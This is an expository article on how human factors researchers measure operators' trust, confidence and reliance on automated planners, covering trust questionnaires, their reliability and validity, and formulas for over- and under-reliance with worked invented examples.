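# Trust, Confidence and Over-Reliance in Work with Automated Planners

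## Automated planners, their operators and the quantities measured

An automated planner is software that proposes a route, schedule or other sequence of actions to reach a goal. Delivery companies use planners to order the stops on a van's route, and military researchers have built planners that divide search and tracking tasks among unmanned aircraft and boats. A person, the operator, usually decides whether to accept, change or reject each proposal. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, often try to find out whether operator and planner work well together by asking operators how much they trust the planner and how confident they feel. What researchers can learn from the answers depends on what the planner computes, what the operator does with the result, and what "trust" and "confident" mean.

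### How a planner picks a plan

A planner starts from a goal, some data about the world and a set of constraints, such as a vehicle's fuel or a customer's delivery window. It generates candidate plans that meet the constraints, scores them with a formula called the objective function, and proposes the best scorer it has found. A common form is a weighted sum,

$$S = w_1q_1 + w_2q_2 + \dots + w_nq_n,$$

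where each $q$ measures one feature of the plan (minutes of driving, say, or area searched) and each weight $w$ sets how much that feature counts. Costs such as driving time get a negative weight.

People use software to plan delivery routes because there are too many possible routes for a person to compare. In the larger of the two datasets described in *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022), an average route has 148 stops, which can be ordered in roughly $10^{258}$ ways. A computer can't try them all either, but good algorithms find short routes quickly.

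A round with three stops shows how the best-scoring plan can be wrong. Suppose a van leaves depot D, visits customers A, B and C, and returns. The planner's data give these driving times in minutes: D–A 10, D–B 12, D–C 15, A–B 6, B–C 7, A–C 12. Its objective function counts only driving minutes. But the driver knows that a street market on Thursdays lengthens the trip between A and B from 6 minutes to 18.

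| Round | Minutes in the planner's data | Minutes on a Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| D–A–B–C–D | 38 | 50 |
| D–A–C–B–D | 41 | 41 |
| D–B–A–C–D | 45 | 57 |

The planner proposes the 38-minute round every day because its formula has no term for the day of the week. On Thursdays that round takes 50 minutes, and the driver could have done the job in 41. Checking the arithmetic again would not help, because it contains no mistake.

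Engineers call a planner brittle when it tends to fail in situations its designers did not provide for. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), attribute brittleness to the way an optimisation algorithm uses only the quantifiable variables that its designers judged critical. Their planner, for a team of unmanned vehicles, scored schedules on five quantities: area covered, search tasks assigned, targets tracked, hostile targets destroyed and fuel efficiency. In one version, operators could switch each quantity on or off during the mission. "On" meant a weight of 1.0 and "off" a weight of 0.05, except for hostile targets destroyed, where "off" meant 0 so that the planner would never schedule an attack without permission. Operators could therefore correct a wrong weight but could not add a sixth quantity.

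Real drivers seem to act on things that route formulas leave out. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) lists good parking spots, petrol stations, narrow streets and slow traffic among them. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (Holani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found in the Amazon data that drivers' routes differ systematically from the shortest-time tour, mainly because drivers finish one zone before they start the next. A model that learned only the travel costs between zones crossed from one cluster of zones to another 11 to 18% more often than the drivers did. With added rules that rewarded staying within a cluster, it crossed 2 to 6% less often than the drivers.

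Drivers could also depart from the shortest tour out of habit, so their departures do not prove that they were right. Amazon rated the routes for quality on criteria that included customer satisfaction, productivity and the driver's experience, and all 3,072 test routes had its top rating. The departures were therefore at least compatible with good work. However, the data set includes only the routes that drivers drove, so it cannot show how the shortest tour would have performed on the same morning.

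Language models now make plans too, but without a written objective function that an operator can inspect. Earlier studies found them poor at planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, however, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning tasks, while the strongest conventional planner solved 234. Such benchmark tasks describe the whole problem, whereas the driver's difficulty with the street market comes from information that nobody wrote down. Even a more capable planner will miss that information unless someone supplies it.

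### The operator's cycle

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (2011), Cummings, How and colleagues describe work in which one operator supervised four unmanned vehicles that searched an area, tracked the targets they found and attacked the hostile ones. The planner could assign ten tasks to four vehicles in less than a second, but the operator had to approve each new set of tasks before it went to the vehicles.

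A cycle begins with an alert. When the planner finds a schedule with a predicted score 10% above the current one's, a button on the map turns green and flashes. Pressing it opens a screen with three schedules: the current one, the planner's proposal, and a working copy that the operator can alter. Coloured shapes show how much ground each schedule would cover and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks it includes, so the operator can compare them at a glance. To change the plan, the operator drags an unassigned task into the working copy, and the planner tries to build a schedule that contains it. If time, fuel or a more important task prevents this, the dragged task pops back out. The operator then accepts the proposal or the working copy, or cancels and keeps the current schedule. Until the next alert, the operator monitors the plan using a graph of expected and actual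 performance.

The alert and the graph are both based on the planner's own formula, so neither can warn of something the formula leaves out. The operator has to know about it from another source.

Operator intervention can add a good deal to an automated planner's performance. In the experiment, nine operators who changed about 30% of the proposed schedules found up to 50% more targets than a stand-in who accepted every schedule. They did no better at tracking targets or destroying hostile ones, which the planner already handled well. The nine were a selected group, the only ones among 31 participants who followed the instruction to look at new schedules when prompted, and they outperformed the other 22. The stand-in was deliberately passive and never added a search task unprompted, so some of the gain may come from the operators' extra search tasks and not from editing schedules.

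Clare et al. found in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (2012) that more frequent prompts to replan made both the operators and the whole system perform worse.

Planning for Mars rovers follows the same steps, but much more slowly. On 8 and 10 December 2025 the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had planned from orbital images and slope data. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that engineers first ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers made small changes. They adjusted the route at one narrow corridor because photographs from the ground, which Claude had not received,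 showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. This does not quite match NASA JPL's account, in which the model worked from the same imagery that human planners use. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so the operators can only wait for the result once they have sent the plan.

### Trust, confidence, reliance and performance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) provides the field's usual definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in situations "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent may be a person or a machine. The goals are those of the person doing the trusting, which matters for planners because the objective function may encode slightly different ones. Trust also requires vulnerability, so an operator who could check every plan without effort, or who would lose nothing from a bad one,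 would have no need to trust the planner.

Lee and See place this attitude in a sequence taken from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, illustrate the difference with a car's navigation system. A driver says she trusts it to find the best route at rush hour, but then takes her usual road. She may well trust it by Lee and See's definition, but she does not by Mayer's.

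Using "trust" only for the attitude leaves "reliance" as a separate word for the act. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) gives another reason for the distinction: researchers can observe reliance directly, but they have to infer trust, a psychological construct, mostly from questionnaires. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), which studies plans written by language models, also treats trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as what users do, such as adopting a system's advice or modifying its output.

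Confidence is narrower than trust. It is how sure an operator is that a particular plan, or a piece of their own work, is right. An operator can trust a planner in general but have little confidence in its current schedule. Self-confidence is the operator's belief that they can do the task without the planner. It matters because operators choose between relying on the planner and relying on themselves. Lee and See cite a 1997 study of a vehicle navigation aid in which the system's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they felt sure of finding their own way.

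Surveys do not always distinguish between confidence in the plan, in the planner and in oneself. Clare and colleagues asked operators to rate their workload, performance, confidence and satisfaction with the planner's plans from 1 to 5. "Confidence" in this list could mean any of the three.

Team performance is the measured result of operator and planner working together, such as targets found or minutes driven, and someone has to choose the measure. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which six participants were encouraged to maximise the value of the targets and minimise mission time. Plans scored best on those two measures when operators could not change the planner's weights. The experimenters later found that participants had set their own limits on risk and picked plans accordingly. The lower scores when operators could change the weights may reflect a disagreement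 about goals more than poor planning.

An invented example shows how the five quantities differ. An operator supervising unmanned vehicles receives a new schedule. She has watched the planner neglect the south-east of the map all morning and would rate her trust in it at 2 out of 5. She doubts that this schedule is right, so her confidence in the plan is low. She is sure she could build a better one if she had two minutes to spare, so her self-confidence is high. But she has to identify a target and answer a message from the command centre, so she accepts the schedule unchanged. Her reliance is complete, and a log of her clicks would look the same as that of an operator who trusted the planner entirely. Team performance may be good or bad, depending on what is in the south-east.

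*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses "reliance without trust", and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. Lack of time is only one possible cause of such reliance. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted AI less than their teaching assistants but relied on it more, because it was always available and nobody judged them for asking. They were seeking help with coursework, not approving plans, so the case shows only that people in real settings can rely more on what they trust less. Lee and See describe the opposite case, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but do not have enough time to engage it.

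Older work calls inappropriate reliance misuse or disuse. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions, and disuse as its neglect or underutilisation, which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. For planners the corresponding terms are over-reliance, accepting a plan that one should have changed or rejected, and under-reliance, changing or rejecting a plan that one should have accepted. Misuse and disuse often describe how a person uses a whole system, whereas over-reliance and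 under-reliance apply to single plans, so the same operator can over-rely on one plan and under-rely on another.

### From a trust rating to a claim about results

Trust ratings would matter little if they only described how operators feel, and researchers usually want more from them. Clare and colleagues justify their survey partly on the ground that confidence and trust influence how well the system performs. The inference from operators' trust in the planner to good joint performance has three steps.

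1. The rating measures trust. This fails if the questionnaire picks up something else, such as a liking for the display or satisfaction with one's own work.
2. Trust governs reliance. The hurried operator breaks this link, and Lee and See themselves write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".
3. That reliance improves results. On a Thursday it does not: the driver who trusts the planner and follows it spends nine minutes longer on the road than the one who overrules it and goes to C before B.

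Ratings can be only weakly correlated with results even when each link between them is fairly strong. Suppose that each link is a simple linear relation with a correlation of 0.7, and that ratings and results have no other connection. The correlation between ratings and results is then $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$, so ratings account for about 12% of the variation in results. These figures are made up, and 0.7 is generous for some of the links. If the planner is bad enough that relying on it does harm, the last correlation becomes negative and so does the product, which means that higher ratings go with worse results.

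Performance can also affect trust. In Lee and See's model, operators who rely on the automation see how it performs and adjust their trust, which in turn affects how much they rely on it. An operator who fills in the questionnaire after a successful mission may report high trust because the mission went well. A real association between higher trust and better performance therefore does not, on its own, show whether trust contributed to the performance.

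## What trust questionnaires measure

Researchers cannot observe an operator's trust in a planner directly, so they rely on indirect evidence to judge whether a rating measures it. They check whether a person's answers agree with one another, whether ratings fall when the planner gets worse, and what else makes ratings rise or fall.

### The instruments

Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, reviewed 173 experiments on trust in machines and found 62 different questionnaires. A third of the experiments used questions the experimenters had written themselves, and about an eighth used a single question. The most popular established questionnaire, used in about a fifth of the experiments, was a 12-item checklist usually cited from a 2000 article by Jian, Bisantz and Drury.

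*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes a scale built from words rather than from a theory of trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped the team settle on 96 words. Another 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust, and 30 more rated how similar the 30 strongest words were to each other. None of these people was judging a machine they had just used. The team then sorted the words into groups and wrote a statement for each.

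Respondents mark each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The table paraphrases the statements and gives the answers of two invented van drivers. One has followed the route planner for two years and knows it doesn't account for the Thursday street market, while the other started on Monday.

| Statement about the planner | Experienced driver | New driver |
|---|---|---|
| It deceives people | 1 | 1 |
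| It acts in an underhand way | 1 | 1 |
| I suspect its aims, actions or output | 4 | 2 |
| I am wary of it | 6 | 3 |
| What it does will cause harm | 2 | 1 |
| I feel confident in it | 4 | 4 |
| It gives security | 4 | 4 |
| It has integrity | 5 | 4 |
| I can depend on it | 4 | 4 |
| It works reliably | 4 | 4 |
| I can trust it | 4 | 4 |
| I know it well | 7 | 2 |

The original scoring treats the five negative statements as trust in reverse, so the researcher subtracts each of those answers from 8 and then averages all twelve numbers. Both drivers score 4.83. Many researchers instead average the answers to the seven positive and the five negative statements separately. The experienced driver then scores 4.57 for trust and 2.80 for distrust, and the new driver 3.71 and 1.60. The single score hides that the experienced driver has a definite reason to be wary, while the new driver hardly knows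 the planner. But the separate trust scores are misleading too, because most of the gap between them comes from the last statement, which is about familiarity, and a driver can know a planner well without trusting it. Without that statement, the experienced driver would score 4.17 for trust and the new driver 4.00.

Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire, also from 2000, uses 25 items to measure five parts of trust: the system's reliability, its technical competence, how well the user understands it, the user's faith in it and the user's personal attachment to it. Later researchers drew on this work for questionnaires on air-traffic control and on trust in different cultures. Tests have given the division into these five parts little support. According to Razin and Feigh, the answers of the first 75 respondents formed five groups, but not the five that Madsen and Gregor proposed, and a later test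 found four. Another researcher kept only the three strongest parts.

Körber's questionnaire is broader. Its items, listed in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), concern whether the system interprets situations correctly, whether its developers are trustworthy, and whether people should be careful with unfamiliar automation. Averaging all 19 items would mix opinions of the planner with opinions of its developers and of automation in general.

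A questionnaire with twelve or more items takes too long to answer in the middle of a task, so researchers who want to follow trust as it changes usually ask one question. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people move a slider between no trust and complete trust after each of 40 trials. Scores from a single question are noisier, because a slip or a misreading changes the whole score and there are no other answers to average it out.

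Before the trials, the same participants rated six statements about machines in general, for instance that they tend to trust a machine until it gives them a reason not to. Such questionnaires measure an operator's general propensity to trust machines rather than their trust in any particular planner.

### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results. Researchers mostly report internal consistency, which is how well the answers to different items agree, and summarise it with Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ items on a common scale whose answers have an average correlation of $\bar r$ with one another,

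$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

Alpha rises with the number of items even if the items are no better. With an average correlation of 0.4 between items, three items give an alpha of 0.67 and twelve give 0.89. Razin and Feigh expect at least 0.8 from a well-established scale, but they treat values above about 0.95 as a warning that the items repeat each other.

Validity is whether the questionnaire measures trust. A high alpha doesn't establish validity, because twelve questions about the colours of the map display might agree with each other just as well. Evidence of validity has to come from outside the questionnaire. Scores should be higher for a good system than for a bad one, correlate with other measures of trust, and help to predict what people do. Of the 62 instruments, 24% came with no analysis of reliability or validity, and another 24% came with only alpha.

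The Jian checklist has good reliability, with alphas above 0.85 in most studies, but its development is less sound. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database point out that the original participants rated words, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements. Both the reviewers and Razin and Feigh also noticed that the word groups behind the statements match those participants formed when thinking about trust between people, which differed from the groups for trust in machines. Participants linked integrity with honour in people but not in machines, so a driver who gives a planner 5 for integrity may mean only that it is soundly built.

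Jian and colleagues called their scale a proposal and said it could be tested by making a system worse and seeing whether ratings fall. Two recent projects have done this for AI systems. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) showed 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of an AI system behaving well and one of an AI system behaving badly. The systems were a chatbot and a self-driving car. On the seven positive items, the chatbot averaged 4.57 when it behaved well and 2.00 when it behaved badly, and the car averaged 4.10 and 2.06.

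*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies that used written scenarios with a total of about 900 participants. In the first two, each person read about an app or a self-driving car that performed well or badly, or that treated its users fairly or unfairly. Average scores for the good and bad versions differed by at least 1.5 standard deviations in every comparison.

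So the checklist does respond to how good a system is, but the studies used crude contrasts. The bad chatbot said that the sky is brown, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. An operator supervising a planner has to notice much smaller faults, such as a schedule that leaves one corner of the map unsearched, and these studies can't show whether ratings would reflect those faults. The participants also had nothing to lose if the system failed, although vulnerability is part of Lee and See's definition of trust. This gap is common in trust experiments. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a survey of such experiments, found that their protocols did not fully include the three elements it takes from theories of trust: vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude.

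McGrath and colleagues also cut the checklist down to three items about whether people are confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it. The short form separated good from bad systems about as well as the full one, so it is convenient for repeated use. The short form's alpha was 0.97. By the formula above, three items reach that only if their average correlation is above 0.9, so completing the short form is close to answering one question three times. That reduces noise but adds little breadth. Both van drivers would score 4.00 on it.

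A single trust score is harder to interpret than a difference between two systems' scores. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the Jian checklist skews responses towards positive ratings. An average of 5 out of 7 therefore does not show that operators trust a planner more than they distrust it. Gutzwiller and colleagues also counted at least 100 reports that had used the checklist unaltered.

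*The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, a study of NASA's Playbook tool by Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski, suggests that negative items can raise trust scores. Playbook lets astronauts arrange their own working day. The researchers gave the checklist to 31 people who had used the tool, and the average score was 5.94. The positive items averaged 5.40. The negative items averaged 1.27, which becomes 6.73 after reversal and raises the overall score about half a point above the positive average. Hardly anyone suspects a timeline editor of deceit, so the items about deceit and underhand behaviour raise its trust score almost automatically. The same would presumably happen with most route planners.

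Researchers often change the checklist as well. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI alter the questionnaires they borrow, for example by writing "artificial intelligence" in place of "system". They made a similar substitution but then tested the altered version, which few others do. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers this checklist, warns that changing parts of a validated survey can easily undermine it. Alpha is a poor check on such changes, because it stayed high in studies that kept very different numbers of items. Kohn et al. (2021) also complain that newcomers to the field write their own trust questions and never validate them.

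### One dimension or two

The original scoring makes sense only if distrust is simply low trust. Jian and colleagues concluded that it is, because ratings of trust and distrust correlated at about −0.95. But those ratings were of words, so the correlation means that people consider a word they associate strongly with trust, such as "loyalty", to be far from distrust. It doesn't follow that a person who trusts a planner feels no distrust of it. An experienced driver, for example, can depend on the planner from Friday to Wednesday and be on guard against it on Thursdays.

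The opposition is weaker when people rate actual systems. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between trust and distrust scores. This probably overstates the link for operators who all use the same planner, because it pools ratings of very good and very bad systems, and the difference between those systems moves the two scores in opposite directions. A calculation from the averages and spreads in each group gives a correlation of roughly −0.46 among people who had watched the same video.

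They also used factor analysis, which identifies groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. A model with separate trust and distrust factors fitted the answers better than a model with one factor. On a common measure of misfit, the one-factor model scored 0.157 and the two-factor model 0.103, both above the 0.06 they wanted to stay below. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, although in their first study the item on wariness belonged partly to both.

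The second factor could also come from the wording of the items, since all five distrust items are negative and all seven trust items are positive. Some people misread negative statements, and others tend to agree with any statement, so negative items often group together whatever their subject. Scharowski and colleagues accept that this could have produced their result. They argue for two attitudes partly because trust correlated more strongly with pleasant feelings and distrust more strongly with unpleasant ones. But the questions about feelings also came in positive and negative sets, so a habit of answering positive and negative words differently might produce the same pattern. A better test would include positively worded distrust items or find something that raises distrust without lowering trust.

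Whether people have two attitudes therefore remains open. Scharowski and colleagues advise strongly against using a single score, while McGrath and colleagues use one and find that it works. A single score can tell a good system from a bad one because the scores on both halves of the checklist change. Two scores are better for finding out what is wrong between an operator and a planner, and they require no extra questions because they come from the same twelve answers.

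### What else moves a rating

A trust rating can mislead in two ways. The rating may change when the operator's trust has not, which is measurement error. Trust itself may also change for a reason unrelated to the planner's ability. In that case, the questionnaire measures trust correctly, but that trust has a poor basis.

The result of the last trial seems to have the latter kind of effect. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, people first studied 150 pictures. In each trial, they picked which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. Then they rated their trust from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

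Wrong advice reduced trust in the aid more when the trial ended badly. Among people who first picked the right picture, trust fell by 5.0 points on average if they then followed the bad advice and got the answer wrong, and by 3.7 if they ignored it and got the answer right. The aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out.

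The evidence for outcome bias is only suggestive, because the experimenters did not choose who followed the advice. People may have given in to it when they were less sure of the picture, and being led into a mistake is a different experience from spotting one. The effect is also small compared with that of correct advice, which raised trust by between 1.2 and 1.9 points. The change in trust was probably real, but it did not accurately reflect the aid's ability. Operators of planners may be more exposed to outcome bias than people who look at pictures, because weather, traffic or an enemy's movements can ruin a sound plan.

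Trust scores can also vary with how easy and pleasant people find a tool to use. Marquez and colleagues had participants place or rearrange 24 activities on a crew timeline in each of nine trials. Participants made the schedule themselves, and the scheduling tool, Playbook, highlighted any activity that broke a constraint. Afterwards they filled in the trust checklist and a questionnaire on the experience of using Playbook. Trust correlated at 0.69 with how attractive they found the tool, at 0.64 with how efficient they found it and at 0.41 with how clear they found it. It did not correlate significantly with workload or scheduling experience.

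Some of the correlation between usability and trust scores reflects real trust, because a tool that shows broken constraints clearly is more helpful and so deserves more trust. Some of it comes from overlap between the questionnaires. One of the usability scores is for dependability, which correlated with trust at 0.67, and the trust checklist also has an item on dependability. The correlation with attractiveness looks like a general liking for the tool that affects every answer, which would be measurement error if it did not change how far people trusted the tool.

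Marquez and colleagues' data can't show that usability promotes trust, which is their reason for recommending that it be improved. People answered the usability and trust questionnaires at the end, and those who trusted Playbook may have found it more pleasant because they trusted it. Playbook was also equally reliable for everyone, so differences in its performance could not explain differences in trust. Usability might matter less with a planner that sometimes fails.

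An operator's trust in a planner partly reflects a general propensity to trust, which the operator had before using the planner. In the picture experiment, people who scored 10 points higher on propensity trusted an equally reliable aid about 4.5 points more. In the regression, an aid that was right 90% of the time instead of 70% was estimated to raise trust by about 26 points. McGrath and colleagues found that trust in an AI system was usually associated with a propensity to trust machines, but mostly not with a propensity to trust people.

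The Playbook study found no significant link with its own measure of propensity. But with 31 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. Researchers who compare two planners using different groups of operators can measure propensity beforehand and adjust for it. If the same operators rate both planners, most of the effect of propensity cancels out.

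Differences in scores that come from wording are measurement error. Razin and Feigh warn that items with similar phrasing attract similar answers, which raises alpha without making the questionnaire any better. Mixing positive and negative items guards against people who agree with everything, but it can also create the apparent second factor described above. Ordinary words can also be ambiguous. An operator who gives a 6 for being confident in "the system" may have in mind the planner, the display or the whole control room.

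Trust ratings depend on when people are asked, because trust changes with experience. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, found that ratings rose during a simulated automated drive. In a 1992 experiment that Yang and colleagues describe, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust after every trial. Ratings rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed, on trials 26 and 40. A questionnaire at the end of such an experiment measures trust only at that moment, so two studies may disagree simply because they asked at different times.

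Which questionnaire is used can matter as much as when it is given. After their last trial, participants in the picture experiment also filled in versions of the Jian checklist and of an older questionnaire by Muir and Moray.

| How often the aid was right | Slider after the last trial | Jian checklist | Muir and Moray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

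In the 80% group, the average slider score was almost 20 points higher than the checklist score, even though the same people rated the same aid at the end of the same short session. Their trust is unlikely to have fallen that much between the last trial and the questionnaire, so most of the gap must come from the questions. All three instruments ranked the three aids correctly, which is reassuring for anyone who compares planners with a single instrument. But a rule such as "operators should score at least 70" would mean something different with each instrument.

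### The case for keeping questionnaires

Despite these flaws, some things can be learned only by asking. The hurried operator's clicks, for example, do not show her distrust, so an employer who saw only the clicks would have no reason to improve the planner or give her more time. Questions can also show how operators weigh different system faults. Work on the air-traffic control questionnaire found that one failure leading to an accident damaged trust more than frequent false alarms did. That questionnaire has no published validation, so the finding is tentative, but counting how often controllers used the system would not have revealed it.

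Trust ratings may also help predict whether people will take up a system. In the first two studies by McGrath and colleagues, a model that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to use each of the AI systems they had read about. This figure overstates how well the model would predict adoption, because participants rated trust and intention one after the other, on similar seven-point scales. One of the intention items was also that they would follow the system's recommendation, which is close to saying that they trust it. McGrath and colleagues call for studies of actual behaviour.

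Razin and Feigh report that a trust questionnaire published by McKnight and colleagues in 2011 predicted usage moderately to strongly among 359 people, though they class its usage questions as measures of intention. Such predictions are most useful when people can choose whether to use a system, as shoppers and app users can. Operators usually don't choose their planner, but they do decide whether to accept the plan it gives them.

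## Reliance, and how far trust ratings predict it

Researchers measure reliance by reducing a log of what operators did with each plan to a number, but some of the obvious measures don't distinguish careful operators from careless ones.

### Counting what operators do

For a planner that proposes a plan and waits for the operator's response, the simplest measure of reliance is acceptance, the share of plans the operator sends out unchanged. An override is any other response, whether the operator edits the plan, replaces it or keeps the old one.

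Other automation takes over a task for as long as the operator leaves it switched on. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied this kind of automation with US Army aviators in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. They recorded delegation (the aviator switched the automation on unprompted), compliance (the aviator switched it on after a prompt) and the share of time under automatic control.

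Compliance also matters for planners that issue alerts. Most participants in the unmanned-vehicle experiment by Cummings and colleagues did not look at new schedules when prompted. If a researcher counted only opened schedules, someone who ignored nine alerts, then opened and accepted the tenth schedule, would have an acceptance rate of 100%.

Researchers also use the same words for different things. Ranes and colleagues use "reliance" to mean time under automatic control. Patton (2023) explains in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* that in work on alarms, "compliance" means agreeing with an alarm, "reliance" means agreeing that all is well when no alarm sounds, and "dependence" covers both.

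None of these measures shows whether the operator was right. For that, someone has to judge which plans were sound. Suppose a planner proposes $S$ sound plans and $F$ flawed ones, and the operator accepts $s$ of the sound plans and $f$ of the flawed ones. Then

$$\text{acceptance} = \frac{s+f}{S+F}, \qquad \text{over-reliance} = \frac{f}{F}, \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{S-s}{S}.$$

The number of correct decisions is $s + (F - f)$, the sound plans accepted plus the flawed plans rejected.

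Take two invented operators who each receive 80 sound and 20 flawed plans.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans accepted | 78 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Flawed plans accepted | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Acceptance | 90% | 90% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 90% |
| Under-reliance | 2.5% | 10% |
| Correct decisions | 86 | 74 |

Operator B accepts 90% of the sound plans and 90% of the flawed ones, as we would expect from someone who rejected ten plans at random. Compared with accepting every plan, which would have given 80 correct decisions, Operator A's checking produced six more correct decisions and Operator B's six fewer.

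Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculate how widely the number of correct decisions can vary at a given acceptance rate. With this planner and an acceptance rate of 90%, it can range from 70 out of 100, if all ten rejected plans were sound, to 90, if all ten were flawed. They also warn that an interface change can improve decisions just by making people accept more plans. If Operator B stopped checking and accepted every plan, the number of correct decisions would rise from 74 to 80, although Operator B would be no better at spotting flawed plans.

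Operator A overrode about 40% of flawed plans, which is fairly realistic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested people's use of AI advice, participants also overrode wrong advice in about 40% of cases.

The formulas have limits when the advice is a plan. They count rejecting a flawed plan as correct even if the operator replaces it with a worse one. They also give equal weight to a delivery round that takes three minutes too long and a route that strands a rover in sand. Plans usually differ by degrees, so someone also has to decide how bad a plan must be to count as flawed.

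### The operator's own plan as a yardstick

An operator who accepts a flawed plan may have given up a better one, or might have made the same mistake without help. The over-reliance rate counts both as the same failure. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) separate the two cases by asking people to decide before they see the advice and again afterwards.

They leave out cases where the person's first decision matches the advice, because nobody can tell from these whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Two ratios summarise the rest. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

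Suppose Operators A and B had each drafted a plan before seeing the planner's proposal, and their drafts compared with the proposals as follows.

| Planner's plan | Operator's draft | Missions | A accepts | B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Sound | Flawed | 30 | 28 | 22 |
| Flawed | Sound | 13 | 5 | 11 |
| Flawed | Flawed | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Operator A's relative AI reliance is 93% (28 of 30) and Operator B's is 73% (22 of 30). Relative self-reliance, measured by how often the operator kept a sound draft, is 62% (8 of 13) for Operator A and 15% (2 of 13) for Operator B.

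Operator A accepted 12 flawed plans, but gave up a sound draft for only five of them. Schemmer and colleagues consider this distinction important, especially ethically, because it separates people the AI misled from people who would have gone wrong anyway. It matters less to whoever carries out the plans, since all 12 flawed plans went ahead. An employer who wants to know how many flawed plans get past the operator should use the ordinary over-reliance rate.

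Having two ratios also makes it easier to see when people have simply become more willing to follow advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants followed good advice more often when explanations included examples than when they were based on features of the case (higher relative AI reliance). But with example-based explanations, they also resisted bad advice less often than with no explanation at all (lower relative self-reliance).

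Asking participants for a first decision has become standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found this method in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed. But most of those studies used short decisions, and the method is awkward for plans.

The first difficulty is effort. Judging whether a hotel review looks fake takes a minute, but ordering 148 delivery stops by hand takes far longer and is the job the planner is there to do. Operators who draft a plan also come to know the problem better than those who only see the proposal. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may also anchor on their first answer, and that many real decisions don't include an independent human decision.

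It is also hard to say when two plans agree. If a question has only two possible answers, two wrong answers must be the same, but two flawed schedules can have entirely different flaws, and two sound ones may share hardly any steps. The table above avoids this problem by treating plans of the same quality as if they agreed.

Finally, operators often edit the plans they are offered. Schemmer and colleagues exclude final decisions that differ from both the first decision and the advice, and describe them as collaboration more than reliance. An operator who drags one more search task into the unmanned-vehicle planner's proposed schedule ends up with a plan that differs from both. Excluding these cases would leave out much of what a good operator does.

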